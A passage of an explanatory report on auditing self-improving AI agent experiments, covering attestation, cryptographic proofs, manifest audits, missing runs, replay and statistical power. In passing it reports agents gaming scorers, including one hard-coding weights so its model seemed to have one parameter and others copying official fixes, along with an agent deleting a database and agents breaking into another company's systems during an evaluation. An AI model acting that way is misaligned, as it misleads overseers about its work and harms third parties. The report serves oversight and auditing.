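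Attesting single answers added much more overhead in relative terms. Each signature took about 23 to 32 milliseconds, while the smallest model took less than one millisecond to load its input, answer and store the output. The overhead ranged from about 40% for an image model to 3,955% for that smallest model. Duddu and colleagues reduced it to between 17% and 117% by attesting a signing key once and then signing each answer with that key in software.

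In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety and knowledge benchmarks on the language model Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The model's owner and the auditor send encrypted files to the enclave, so neither has to show the other its model or its test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result and its attestation in a transparency log. A user can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that received the published score.

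The costs were much higher than in Duddu and colleagues' tests:

| Where the model ran | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Ordinary processor, same number of cores | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor | $0.12 | 202 |

The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as an ordinary processor and about 48 times as much as a graphics processor. (The introduction to *Attestable Audits* gives the second figure as 21.7, but that compares a graphics processor with an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The invented team's plan allows replies of up to 8,192 tokens. At 1.84 tokens per second, a reply of that length would take about 74 minutes, but the plan allows only 30 minutes for a whole trial.

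The enclave's limited memory also forced the researchers to use a 4-bit version of the model. This version answered 51.4% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the 16-bit version on the graphics processor. The attested score therefore applies to the 4-bit version. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in enclaves to lower the overhead to as little as five times, but have not tested this.

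A self-improving system needs attestations for a series of versions. In *Atlas*, Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) attest each step in producing a model. Each attestation includes the digests of the attestations for that step's inputs, which forms a chain back to the original data. They used Intel's TDX hardware and an extended version of Rekor to fine-tune an older language model (BERT) and a model that ranks search results. Training took less than 8% longer in preliminary tests, but they had not yet done full benchmarking.

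The invented team couldn't attest its whole experiment in this way, because its model runs on another company's servers. It could put the harness and evaluator in an enclave, and the attestation would show which text came back from the provider and how the evaluator scored the resulting patch. The attestation would not show which model wrote the text unless the provider also offered attestations.

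All these systems depend on the hardware maker. Researchers have extracted keys from SGX in an attack called Foreshadow, which Duddu and colleagues cite. Someone with such a key could sign an attestation for a program that never ran. Spoczynski and colleagues assume sound hardware, a trustworthy log and honest verifiers, and they exclude physical attacks. The manifest should include the hardware and firmware versions, so that readers can recognise an attestation made on a system later found to be flawed.

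### Cryptographic proofs of evaluation

A cryptographic proof can show that a program computed a result correctly without requiring anyone to trust the hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. For each output, the owner's software then produces a proof that a model with those weights gives that output for the given input. With a zero-knowledge proof, the reader can check this without seeing the weights. The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proof.

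*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports timings for an existing system called zkLLM, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports timings for another, DeepProve:

| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove one inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Small | 124 million | 104 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 222 s |
| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 526 s |
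| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s |

The DeepProve tests used 32 processor threads and inputs of only 16 tokens, and the times leave out preparation and verification. The two systems ran under different conditions, so the table doesn't show which is faster.

Checking the zkLLM proof took 2.36 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model layer by layer, projects that checking a proof for a model the size of GPT-2 would take about 6 minutes, or 30 seconds with 12 threads.

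If each of the invented team's 1,050 trials made 20 model calls, and one zkLLM proof could cover a whole call, the team would need 21,000 proofs. Making them one after another would take about 94 days, even for a model much weaker than those that agents use in 2026.

The paper that reports the zkLLM timings also describes a lighter protocol, which avoids most of this work by revealing only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, with about 3.4 megabytes of data to send. The guarantee is weaker because checking one path doesn't examine the rest of the computation.

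If a system updates its model's weights, readers may also want proof of the training. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) estimates how long such proofs would take for models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. It adds up timings of individual operations on artificial data rather than measuring complete training runs. None of these results covers a full agent evaluation, in which the agent also uses tools and a test program scores its work.

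### Threats and protections

Duddu and colleagues point out that an attestation guarantees that a computation took place, but not that it was correct. Ganesan's evaluator for the sorting task was backwards and scored worse solutions higher. If it had run in an enclave and sent its results straight to a public log, every signature would have been valid, but the scores would still have been wrong.

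A true and unaltered record can also leave out what a reader needs to know. *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI* (Solozobov, 2026) defines the "container fallacy" as assuming that a record answers a question just because the record exists. In one of the paper's examples, a July 2025 incident on the coding platform Replit, the evidence documents a command an agent ran that deleted a database, but no single record shows what authority the agent had to run it.

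| Threat | What can catch it | What it can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Edited score | An outside copy of the chain's latest digest, or an entry in a public log | A chain that only the team holds |
| Backdated plan | An outside timestamp or registration from before the tests | File dates set by the team; a timestamp, if the team had already tested in secret |
| Omitted run | A plan registered outside before the runs, which lists every run that needs a result | Any protection added after the runs; registration, if no plan mentioned the run |
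| False input | An attestation or proof whose input digest differs from the one in the plan | Every method here, if the plan itself names the false input |
| Compromised evaluator | An attestation or proof that identifies a different program from the approved one | Every method here, if the approved program was already faulty |

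## Auditing a result from its manifest

An outsider who audits a result receives a published claim with its manifest and has to decide whether the records support the claim. In the invented example, the claim is that one edit raised a coding agent's pass rate from 50% to 58%. The audit starts from that number and works back to the evidence:

| Step | What it can reveal | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
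| 1. Find the result record that contains the published number | A number with no record, or one from a different test | No record contains the number |
| 2. Check the digests and signatures | Altered or missing files; signers without authority | Anything fails to match |
| 3. Put the plan, approvals, runs and decision in order of time | A plan written after the scores; an expired approval | The runs began before the plan existed |
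| 4. Match the recorded runs against the planned ones | Omitted, duplicated or extra runs | A planned run has no end state |
| 5. Recompute the score from the stored outputs | Wrong counts; a changed scoring rule | The counts differ and nobody can explain why |
| 6. Read the mutation | Edits outside the mutable surface, or aimed at the evaluator | The edit changed the evaluator or the records |
| 7. Read a sample of traces | Copied answers; work that never took place | Enough passes break the plan's rules to change the verdict |
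| 8. Judge the evaluator | Scores that don't measure what the team claims | The claim needs a different test |

When a step fails, the auditor stops trying to confirm the claim and reports how far the audit got. The claim may still be true. The order of the steps matters because traces are slow to read, and reading them is wasted effort if they belong to another experiment.

### From the published number to the rows

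*EduPluginBench* (Kadir, 2026), a benchmark for software that is meant to catch faults in AI-written plugins for education platforms, automates the first step. Keys link numbers in the manuscript to an analysis of stored rows, and the program that builds the paper stops if it can't resolve a key. A second program recomputes the summaries from the rows and rebuilds the figures and the article. An auditor can therefore trace a number to its evidence without asking the author.

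The rows are worth reading because an overall percentage can hide a difference between models, as one of these numbers does. Kadir had two models write 300 plugins each, and the software could read the format of 50.0% of the 600. All 300 plugins from one model were readable and none from the other were, because the second model wrapped every answer in an extra pair of markers that the rules didn't allow. Kadir reports this split, but a reader who saw only the 50.0% would have no reason to suspect it. None of the 600 plugins passed the first functional check.

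The build program checks the numbers but not the sentences around them, so an auditor still has to compare the wording of each claim with the definition of its number. In Kadir's results section, for example, the 50.0% appears in a sentence with no verb, and readers have to look elsewhere to find out what half the plugins did.

In the invented example, the auditor traces the 58% figure to the result record, D8. The auditor hashes every file independently instead of trusting the digests that the team's software prints. The auditor should get the list of authorised keys and a copy of the latest digest from outside the team.

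The auditor then lists the times and where each one comes from:

```
plan record D1         Monday 08:40         outside timestamp
permission to run      Monday 09:00         budget holder's approval
candidate records      Monday 10:30         team's harness
first trial            Monday 11:00         team's harness
last trial             Thursday 16:00       team's harness
result record D8       Thursday 17:30       public log
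permission to adopt    next Monday 14:00    reviewer's approval
```

The order is right, and the last trial finished before the permission to run expired on Friday. But only the timestamp and the log entry come from outside the team. To check when the trials started, the auditor could ask the model's provider when the first requests arrived. If they arrived on Sunday, the team may have written its plan to fit the scores, and the result is at best a reason to run a proper test.

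### Twelve missing runs

Now suppose the result record has 1,038 rows, although the team planned 1,050 runs. Every digest matches because nobody has altered the record since the team froze it. To find out which trials are missing, the auditor lists every planned trial (7 versions, 50 tasks, 3 trials each) and crosses off the recorded ones. Comparing the totals isn't enough, since 12 duplicate rows could hide 12 missing ones. Kadir's software checked each row against the plan before it scored the 600 plugins, matching them by identity, prompt digest, model revision, seed and token count.

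| Version | Planned | Recorded | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 150 | 138 | 75 |
| Fourth candidate | 150 | 150 | 87 |
| Other five candidates | 750 | 750 | Fewer than 87 each |
| Total | 1,050 | 1,038 | |

All 12 missing trials belong to the parent. The published 50% is 75 of 150, so the team counted them as failures. The parent passed 54% of the trials that have rows, which cuts the candidate's lead from 8 points to less than 4. Whether the decision to adopt the candidate was right depends on what happened to the 12:

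| What happened | Consequence under the plan |
|---|---|
| The parent failed all 12 | The candidate leads by 12 passes, and the decision stands |
| The parent passed 3 or more | The lead is 9 or less, below the required 10 |
| Infrastructure errors stopped all 12 | The parent's error rate is 8%, above the 5% limit, so there is no verdict |
| The team never ran them | The experiment didn't reach its stopping point, so there is no verdict |

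The auditor can conclude that the record doesn't support the decision. An ordinary outage is also very unlikely to have removed the 12 missing rows, which all belonged to the parent. The team ran the trials in shuffled order, and one in seven was the parent's, so the chance of losing only parent rows at random would be less than one in ten billion. The auditor can check that the team shuffled the trials by rebuilding the planned order from the seed, 17, and comparing it with the start times.

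So the cause probably involved the parent, but the auditor can't conclude that somebody deleted the rows. A dishonest team could have removed 12 passes to make its candidate look better, but the rows could also be missing for an innocent reason. The parent doesn't run a project's tests before submitting a patch, so a few of its patches may have broken thousands of tests and produced logs too large for the program that writes the rows. In that case, all 12 were real failures and the published 50% is correct.

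The innocent explanation implies that the missing trials were unlike the other 138, so a calculation that assumes they were similar can't rule it out. Under that assumption, the parent would have passed six or seven of the missing trials, and the chance that it passed two or fewer would be about 1%.

Evidence from outside the manifest may help identify missing runs. Given the identifiers of individual requests, the provider can say whether it served them. Its total bill won't help, because 12 trials cost only about $24 out of $2,100, and agents' costs vary by more than that. Runs sometimes go missing without any dishonesty. Of the three that Ganesan lost before scoring, two stopped when the host computer went down and one when a command window was closed.

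A signed record can also be wrong about what ran. *Pollard* (Syed and Silaghi, 2026) describes a program that records agents' model and tool calls. During tests with paid models, one process kept running after an interruption in its terminal. The starting conditions the researchers then signed for a second experiment understated what they had already spent. They found the error by comparing the figures with a separate spending guard, stopped the second experiment and charged the uncertain amount at its maximum. The remaining $2.64 couldn't pay for the full schedule, and they refused to shrink it after seeing results, so they reported the 20 finished trials as an incomplete experiment.

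If the invented team finds the 12 logs on one of its machines, it can publish a new result record that replaces D8, and the audit can continue. The auditor should still ask the provider to confirm the requests, because nobody recorded digests of those logs at the time. Running 12 new trials wouldn't fill the gap, because they would be new observations, made when everyone already knew that the claim would fail if the parent passed more than two of them. If the logs are never found, the finding should be "not confirmed: 12 of the parent's 150 trials have no result".

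### Reading the change and the traces

Once every run has an end state, the auditor replays the scoring and should get 75 and 87 again. The auditor then reads the mutation, preferably alongside the evaluator's code. The winning edit tells the agent to run the project's existing tests. If the evaluator uses some of those tests too, the agent can check part of its grade before submitting. This isn't cheating, because good programmers work the same way. But the gain may come entirely from submitting fewer patches that break old features, in which case the team should not claim that the agent has become better at finding bugs.

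Traces show how the agent got its passes, including any official fixes it copied. With six such trials among the candidate's 87 passes, an auditor who reads 20 randomly chosen traces from those passes has an 80% chance of finding at least one. Reading 34 raises it to 95%. The auditor should draw the sample only after the team has frozen its records, or the team could alter the traces it knows the auditor will read.

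In one of Ganesan's tasks, agents had to build the smallest model that could add two 10-digit numbers, and the score depended on the number of parameters. One agent "reached one parameter" within 2.5 minutes by rewriting four of its weights as constants in the program, where the scorer didn't count them. Under strict counting, the model had five parameters. The final score looked like a breakthrough, but the agent had listed the trick in its last message as a risk for reviewers to consider.

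An intact trace may still be incomplete. Syed and Silaghi's program links its tree of recorded steps with a form of hash chain. In their tests, it detected all 1,470 harmful alterations and raised no alarm over 120 permitted edits. But it records only the calls that a programmer routes through it. In another test, the researchers deliberately left 120 tool calls and 240 model calls unrecorded, and all 720 trees still passed verification. An auditor therefore needs an independent count of calls, such as the provider's log.

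### Auditing private material

Many teams can't publish everything, because traces may contain customers' data, prompts may belong to somebody else, and a provider's terms may forbid publishing its model's output. Syed and Silaghi publish totals, summaries and a list of digests, but not the raw inputs, which include licensed prompts and transcripts from model providers. An outsider can check that the totals follow from the summaries, but checking the summaries against the raw files requires access that the researchers don't describe giving anyone.

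The digests would make such access more useful, though. The invented team could proceed as follows:

1. Publish the digests of all private files before anyone chooses an auditor.
2. Give the auditor the files under a confidentiality agreement.
3. Let the auditor hash them, compare the digests with the published list and carry out the audit.
4. Publish the auditor's signed report, with the digests of the files examined and a list of the steps left out.

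The public has to trust the auditor's judgement of the files, but a second auditor can confirm that both received the same files. If the team had prepared a cleaner set for the first auditor, its digests wouldn't match the published list.

Redaction needs more care because removing one password changes a file's digest. The team can split each trace into pieces, hash each piece with its own random value, and put a digest of the list of piece digests in the manifest. In the public copy, the team replaces each secret piece with its digest, so anyone can confirm the rest of the trace is unchanged. Only someone with the original can tell whether a missing piece was a password or an embarrassing error, so the auditor should read every removed piece.

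Neither method settles whether a team should publish its held-out tasks. Publishing them lets outsiders find the broken ones, but the next version of the agent may then learn from them. Private test material needs checking as much as any other. Ganesan's agents never saw the private data, yet two of the scorers had loopholes that lasted a full round.

The team could publish a random 10 of its 50 tasks after the experiment and replace them for the next one. The published sample would include at least one broken task 98% of the time if 15 of the 50 were broken, but only 20% of the time if one was. It would probably reveal widespread faults but miss a single bad task, which could decide a narrow result. Somebody has to read all 50 tasks to catch that one. The team could give them all to an auditor immediately and publish them once it stops using them.

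### A valid record of a misleading score

In Ganesan's autonomous run on sorting networks, the evaluator gave worse solutions higher scores. Even if the run had a complete manifest, an auditor might not find this fault until late in the audit. The auditor would find the published result, which tied the record of 180 comparisons, match the digests, account for all six attempts and recompute the stored score exactly. Ganesan's independent checking agent also found the network valid, but none of these checks tests the formula that ranked the solutions.

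With the ends of the scoring range reversed, the formula was:

```
score = (comparisons - 175) / (186 - 175)
```

Step 8 would expose the mistake within a minute, because the formula scores a known solution with 186 comparisons higher than one with 180. Finding the mistake and correcting the scores require no new runs, because the system now keeps the evaluator's raw output and can recalculate from it.

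Had an agent beaten the record, every file in the manifest would have been valid and the reported conclusion false.

Reading the traces would also change how we interpret the tie. Two of the six agents decided that further search was hopeless and returned the existing solution, so the "no improvement" result comes from only four searches. Nobody outside the project can do this audit yet, because Ganesan hasn't deposited the files from the autonomous runs.

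An evaluator can also work perfectly without supporting the claim. Kadir planted 1,440 faults in plugins. The full set of checks caught all of them, while the conventional checks alone caught 365. But the program that confirmed each planted fault and the program that detected it worked from the same specification, and sometimes read the same fields. Kadir therefore treats the perfect score as evidence that the checks are consistent with their own rules, and doesn't claim that they find real defects.

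A separate test used real security faults in Moodle, an education platform. Kadir started with 18 announcements and excluded 2 before the test because their histories were ambiguous. A general-purpose scanner found none of the remaining 16. That test didn't include the education-specific checks, so their performance on real faults would remain unknown even if an auditor confirmed all 1,440 rows.

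### What outside evaluators are promised in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

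According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. OpenAI lists model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with staff. These would be valuable for evaluating a self-improving system, but the list doesn't include a plan fixed before testing, a digest for each file or a row for every planned run.

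OpenAI also presents these assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary document that executives of six companies signed in September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". That wording does not specify what evidence the auditor gets.

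According to Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act specifies situations that require independent assessment. Those requirements don't determine which records the assessor will find, so an evaluator who wants a full experiment manifest will probably have to negotiate for one.

The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states the objection to relying on such promises. An auditor working in the invented team's office with access to every file would still find only 1,038 rows, because nobody saved the missing runs. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. A manifest suits that approach because it ties one claim to the evidence for it.

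Unlike an auditor who has only the manifest, the auditor in the office could ask the engineers about the 12 runs and search the servers for the logs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) mainly argues that testing only the final model misses risks that arise earlier, when the company is already using a model internally. One example it gives is OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Similarly, in a self-improving system, the version that causes harm may be an ancestor of the one the company releases.

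### Cost, confidentiality and independence

Auditing takes skilled people a long time. Apollo's first assessment at OpenAI occupies a team of six for four months. Checking the digests and replaying the scores in the invented example is quick by comparison, but if each trace takes 20 minutes to read, a sample of 34 takes more than 11 hours. A small team may reasonably decide to fully audit only its adopted candidates.

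Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, and it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. These terms are sensible, but they may still leave readers with a conclusion and no evidence for it. If the public report included digests of the removed evidence, a later auditor could at least check that the evidence had not changed.

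The hardest concern is independence, because companies often pay the people who assess them. Koivula and Tlaie warn that many assessors are small enough to depend on a few AI companies, and that some may own shares in those companies or hope to work for them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that evaluators should have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and payment that doesn't depend on what they find. The forum is an industry group whose chair works at Transluce, so its members stand to gain from more evaluation work, but that doesn't make the conditions less reasonable.

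A legally required audit isn't necessarily useful. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The scope of these audits appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A company could limit the audit of a manifest in the same way by asking the auditor to verify only the digests. The auditor's signed report should therefore state who paid, who chose the scope and which of the eight steps the auditor carried out.

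## Repeating the experiment

Suppose a second team receives the invented team's manifest and wants to know whether the edit helps. Of the checks it could run, replay takes the fewest resources and replication usually takes the most. Each check needs different material and supports a different conclusion.

| Check | Needed from the manifest | Must match exactly | May vary | What agreement supports |
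|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored outputs, evaluator, test environment, analysis program | Every verdict and count | Run times; tests already known to be unstable | The team calculated its score correctly |
| Rerun | Parent, candidate, tasks, evaluator, harness, model, settings | All of these inputs | The model's answers, and so the counts | The gain was not just luck in the first runs |
| Replication | The claim and how the team tested it | The meaning of the claim | People, code, tasks, model | The claim holds outside the original set-up |

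### Replay

Li and colleagues' PACE, a security layer for agents, builds the evidence for each decision from an audit record that the software can add to but never rewrite. A verifier can therefore recheck a decision without running the agent again.

When a replay fails, it helps to know which stage failed. *BTS-AgentBench* (2026), which turns telemetry logs into tasks for agents, therefore divides replay into three operations:

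- Selection replay repeats the choice of tasks from frozen inputs, and should return the same tasks in the same order.
- Artifact replay rebuilds each task's expected answers from the source data.
- Trajectory rescoring applies the frozen evaluator to the stored outputs.

If the second team got the same 50 tasks and the same expected answers but counted 86 passes instead of 87, it would look for the fault in the evaluator or its environment.

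A replay can also cover the agent's steps before scoring. Syed and Silaghi's program has a strict mode that returns the stored result of each recorded model or tool call and stops if it finds no match. Strict mode made no new calls in 155 observations. The program's hybrid mode makes a new call when a result is missing, which is convenient during development but would turn part of a replay into a rerun.

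The program looks up a stored result by its place in the run's history as well as by the call's arguments. This matters for coding agents, which often run the same test command before and after editing a file and should get different answers. In the same tests, a simpler cache that matched only the arguments reused a result from the wrong history 930 times.

Recorded tool results are less suitable for testing a new version of the agent. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that use online tools, answers their calls from a recording. An agent may reorder its calls or make extra ones, but any call with no match in the recording returns an error, so a completely new route to the answer counts as a failure. The benchmark uses recordings despite this because live scores would depend on the date of the run. This would be a serious problem for the invented team, because the winning edit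 makes the agent run a project's tests. The parent often did not run them, so a recording of the parent would often lack the results, and the candidate would be penalised for the change being tested.

Replays of real experiments rarely match completely. Li, Yuksel and colleagues reran their evaluators on saved folders from *VeriEvolve*, without calling a model. They first excluded 60 folders left over from an earlier run with the same name, and 2 whose stored verdicts did not reproduce. The verdicts on the remaining 258 all matched, but the 2 mismatches should count, so the fair figure is 258 of 260. Readers can calculate this because the researchers disclose both exclusions.

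### Why the same inputs give different outputs

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then picks one. At the hypothetical team's temperature of 1.0, the software picks at random according to those probabilities. A different token early in a run can lead the agent to open a different file and write a different patch.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the software pick the likeliest token every time, but the outputs can still differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of a sum matters:

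```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

The answer to a request can depend on how many other people are using the model server. The server usually processes requests from several users together in a batch. The size of the batch can change how the processor divides up long sums, and therefore the rounding. Tiny differences in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens ranks first, and everything after that token may then change too.

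Thinking Machines Lab measured this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). It sent one prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers, which were identical for the first 102 tokens. With routines that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds, about 60% longer, with the faster of two deterministic versions.

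Only someone who controls the server can install such routines, so they don't help with a hosted model. They also don't guarantee the same output on different hardware. If the invented team could make its agent fully deterministic, all three trials of a task would give the same result, so its 150 trials per version would contain only 50 observations. It would do better to use a different seed for each trial and record it.

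Concurrency, the number of things running at once, affects agents in other ways. An agent that needs 29 minutes on a quiet machine may exceed a 30-minute limit on a busy one. Li, Yuksel and colleagues started three runs in parallel and found that simultaneous calls made the provider's service fail in several runs at once. They then resumed the runs one at a time from saved checkpoints.

Outside services also change between runs. The same researchers tested one evaluator for the note-taking service Notion and found 75% agreement with the benchmark's own checker. Agreement fell to 50% after the way the data represented people and dates changed, even though the agent was the same.

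### How much repeated runs disagree

Wang and colleagues measured the combined effect of these causes while testing whether RSIHub changes an agent's performance. Using GPT-5.4, they ran an unchanged agent directly, then through RSIHub, then directly again, and repeated this sequence three times for each of two agents on two benchmarks. The last column below comes from their separate evolution experiment, in which each starting agent attempted every task once.

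| Benchmark and agent | Tasks on which direct runs disagreed | Average score, direct | Average score, RSIHub | Single baseline in the evolution experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2, MiniSWE | 16.5% | 59.6% | 56.9% | 56.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2, Codex | 12.0% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 69.7% |
| τ³ Banking, MiniSWE | 18.9% | 24.6% | 22.0% | 27.8% |
| τ³ Banking, Codex | 17.9% | 29.6% | 33.0% | 24.7% |

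Total scores don't show most of the differences between runs. Codex's six direct scores on Terminal-Bench 2 ranged from 60.7% to 65.2%, a difference of four tasks, but two runs typically had different results on about eleven tasks. Matching totals are therefore weak evidence that an agent behaved the same way twice.

The last column gives reason to doubt some of the reported improvements. On the banking tasks, the AHE method raised Codex's score by 9.3 points, from 24.7% to 34.0%. But the unchanged agent averaged 33.0% when Wang and colleagues ran it three times through RSIHub, so most of the gain could come from a baseline that was low by chance. On Terminal-Bench 2, Codex's baseline may have been high by chance, since its 69.7% was higher than all six direct runs. AHE reached 71.9% there, 2.2 points above the baseline but 7.9 above the average of the direct runs.

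The runs may also have differed in date or server load, so these comparisons can't show how large the true gains were. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the controls don't establish the statistical significance of the single-run gains. Evaluators should therefore repeat the parent as often as the candidate, in the same shuffled schedule.

### A rerun of the invented experiment

The second team writes a new plan record for the parent and the fourth candidate, again with 50 tasks and 3 trials per task. The 300 trials cost $600 at the example's price of $2 per trial.

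```
                    parent       candidate    gain        95% interval
first experiment    75 of 150    87 of 150    8 points    -3 to +19
rerun               78 of 150    81 of 150    2 points    -9 to +13
```

The interval shows which true gains are reasonably compatible with the data. A method that produces 95% intervals should capture the true gain in about 95% of experiments. For the first experiment, the calculation is:

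```
standard error  =  sqrt(0.50 x 0.50 / 150  +  0.58 x 0.42 / 150)  =  5.7 points
interval        =  8 plus or minus 1.96 x 5.7  =  -3 to +19
```

Both intervals include zero, so neither experiment shows that the edit helps. The two results don't contradict each other, because even if the true gain were the same in both experiments and nobody had selected the winner, the measured gains would differ by 6 points or more nearly half the time.

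The best estimate of the gain is the rerun's 2 points, because nobody selected either version on its score in the rerun. The team chose the fourth candidate because it had the best of six scores, so its first score probably includes some good luck. The parent's first score probably includes some bad luck, because the candidate was more likely to reach the 10-pass margin if the parent had been unlucky. Adding the results of both runs together gives 168 passes against 153, a gain of 5 points, but that estimate keeps half of the bias from the first run.

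*PACE: Two-Timescale Self-Evolution for Small Language Model Agents* (2026), which describes a different system from Li and colleagues' PACE, reports a drop of this kind. One edit raised the validation score from 80.9% to 83.5%, and the system kept that version after rejecting three later ones. It averaged 81.7% over four trials in the final evaluation. The paper attributes the difference to random variation in conversations with a simulated user, but choosing the highest-scoring version also made a drop likely.

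The reviewer might still keep the invented edit, since running a project's tests is sensible and the rerun gives no clear sign of harm. But the team should stop claiming that it adds 8 points.

### How many trials are enough

The rerun was too small to find a modest gain. With 150 trials per version, a true gain of 5 points would produce an interval entirely above zero only about 14% of the time. Researchers call this probability the power of a test, and a common target is 80%. The number of trials for that target follows from the size of the gain:

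```
trials per version  =  2 x 0.5 x 0.5 x (1.96 + 0.84)^2 / gain^2

gain of 10 points      about   390
gain of  8 points      about   610
gain of  5 points      about 1,570
gain of  2 points      about 9,800
```

The 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of trials needed. Detecting a 5-point gain would take 3,140 trials across both versions and cost $6,280, three times as much as the original experiment with all its candidates.

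This formula assumes that trials are independent and that each has about a 50% chance of passing. The invented experiment doesn't meet these assumptions, because it repeats the same 50 tasks and some are much harder than others. Whether this helps or hurts depends on what the team wants to claim.

Suppose again that half the tasks have a 90% chance of passing and the other half 10%. If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, the only uncertainty comes from variation in the agent's answers, because task difficulty is fixed and the same for both versions. The standard error of the gain falls from 5.7 to 3.5 points, and detecting a 5-point gain takes about 565 trials per version.

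To make a claim about new tasks of the same kind, the team also has to account for the choice of tasks. It can subtract the parent's pass rate from the candidate's on each task, then calculate the standard error from the spread of those 50 differences. If the edit helps on some tasks and wastes time on others, so that its true effect has a standard deviation of 20 points across tasks, the standard error is about 4.5 points.

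| What the team assumes or claims | Interval for a measured gain of 8 points | Trials per version to detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Every trial is independent, with a 50% chance of passing | -3 to +19 | 1,570 |
| The gain is on these 50 tasks | +1 to +15 | 565 |
| The gain is on new tasks of the same kind, paired by task | -1 to +17 | 940, spread over about 314 tasks |

The interval in the middle row excludes zero, so the same 75 and 87 passes could support a narrow claim but not a broad one. None of the rows corrects for choosing the best of six. For the broad claim, repeating the same 50 tasks soon stops helping because the sample of tasks is too small. Even with unlimited trials, the power to detect a 5-point gain would level off at about 42%. Under these assumptions, 690 new tasks with one trial each would match the power of 314 tasks with three trials each, with fewer trials in total.

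Pairing results by task can make a small study convincing. In *VeriEvolve*, the weaker agent solved 6 of 30 file tasks before its workflow evolved and 18 afterwards, gaining 12 and losing none. If each changed task were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a result this one-sided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. The stronger agent went from 27 to 30, with three gains and no losses, and a result that one-sided would occur by chance a quarter of the time.

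Even the convincing result may not be due entirely to a better workflow. The weaker agent had five attempts per task in the starting round and up to 15 rounds in total, and Li, Yuksel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from the extra attempts. Rerunning the original workflow with an equal number of attempts could separate the two causes, which a statistical test can't do.

### Deciding in advance what counts as agreement

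A replay succeeds if all 1,050 verdicts match the original ones, except on tests that the plan already lists as unstable. If the second team adds a test to that list after seeing a mismatch, it should report the number of mismatches under both the original and the revised list.

Some common criteria for a successful rerun are much less reliable than they look. A useless edit would meet the criterion "the candidate scores higher again" about half the time. With 150 trials per version, an edit with a true 8-point gain would fail the criterion "the gain is statistically significant" about 71% of the time. If the rerun must reach the original 10-pass margin again, an edit with a true 8-point gain has a 61% chance of success, and an edit with no gain has a 14% chance. Requiring the new result to fall inside the old interval is not enough either, because an interval from -3 to +19 includes both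 a useless edit and an excellent one.

A better method starts with the smallest gain that would be worth having. If that is 5 points, the plan for the rerun could define three outcomes:

- **Confirmed:** the whole interval is above 0.
- **No useful gain:** the whole interval is below 5 points.
- **Undecided:** anything else.

The hypothetical rerun is inconclusive because its interval runs from -9 to +13 points. With 1,570 independent trials per version, the interval would be about 3.5 points either side of the measured gain. A measured gain above 3.5 points would then confirm the claim, and one below 1.5 points would rule out a useful gain. If the edit had no effect, the experiment would rule out a useful gain about 80% of the time.

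The plan should also fix the number of trials, specify the calculation and state that the first experiment's results won't count.

### Repeating the search and replicating the claim

To test the improvement process itself, the team has to restart it several times. Each restart counts as one observation, no matter how many trials it contains. Five restarts at the original price would cost $10,500.

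Li, Yuksel and colleagues report an unusually exact result from such restarts. For one task, which asks an agent to make uppercase copies of text files, three independent searches for a better evaluator produced byte-for-byte identical files. That is good evidence that the search is stable on this task, but the task left little room for variation because its instructions translate almost directly into checks and the repair only had to replace a tolerant text comparison with an exact one. The searches also used the same method, so they could share a mistake. The researchers revised three evaluators and report identical files for only this one.

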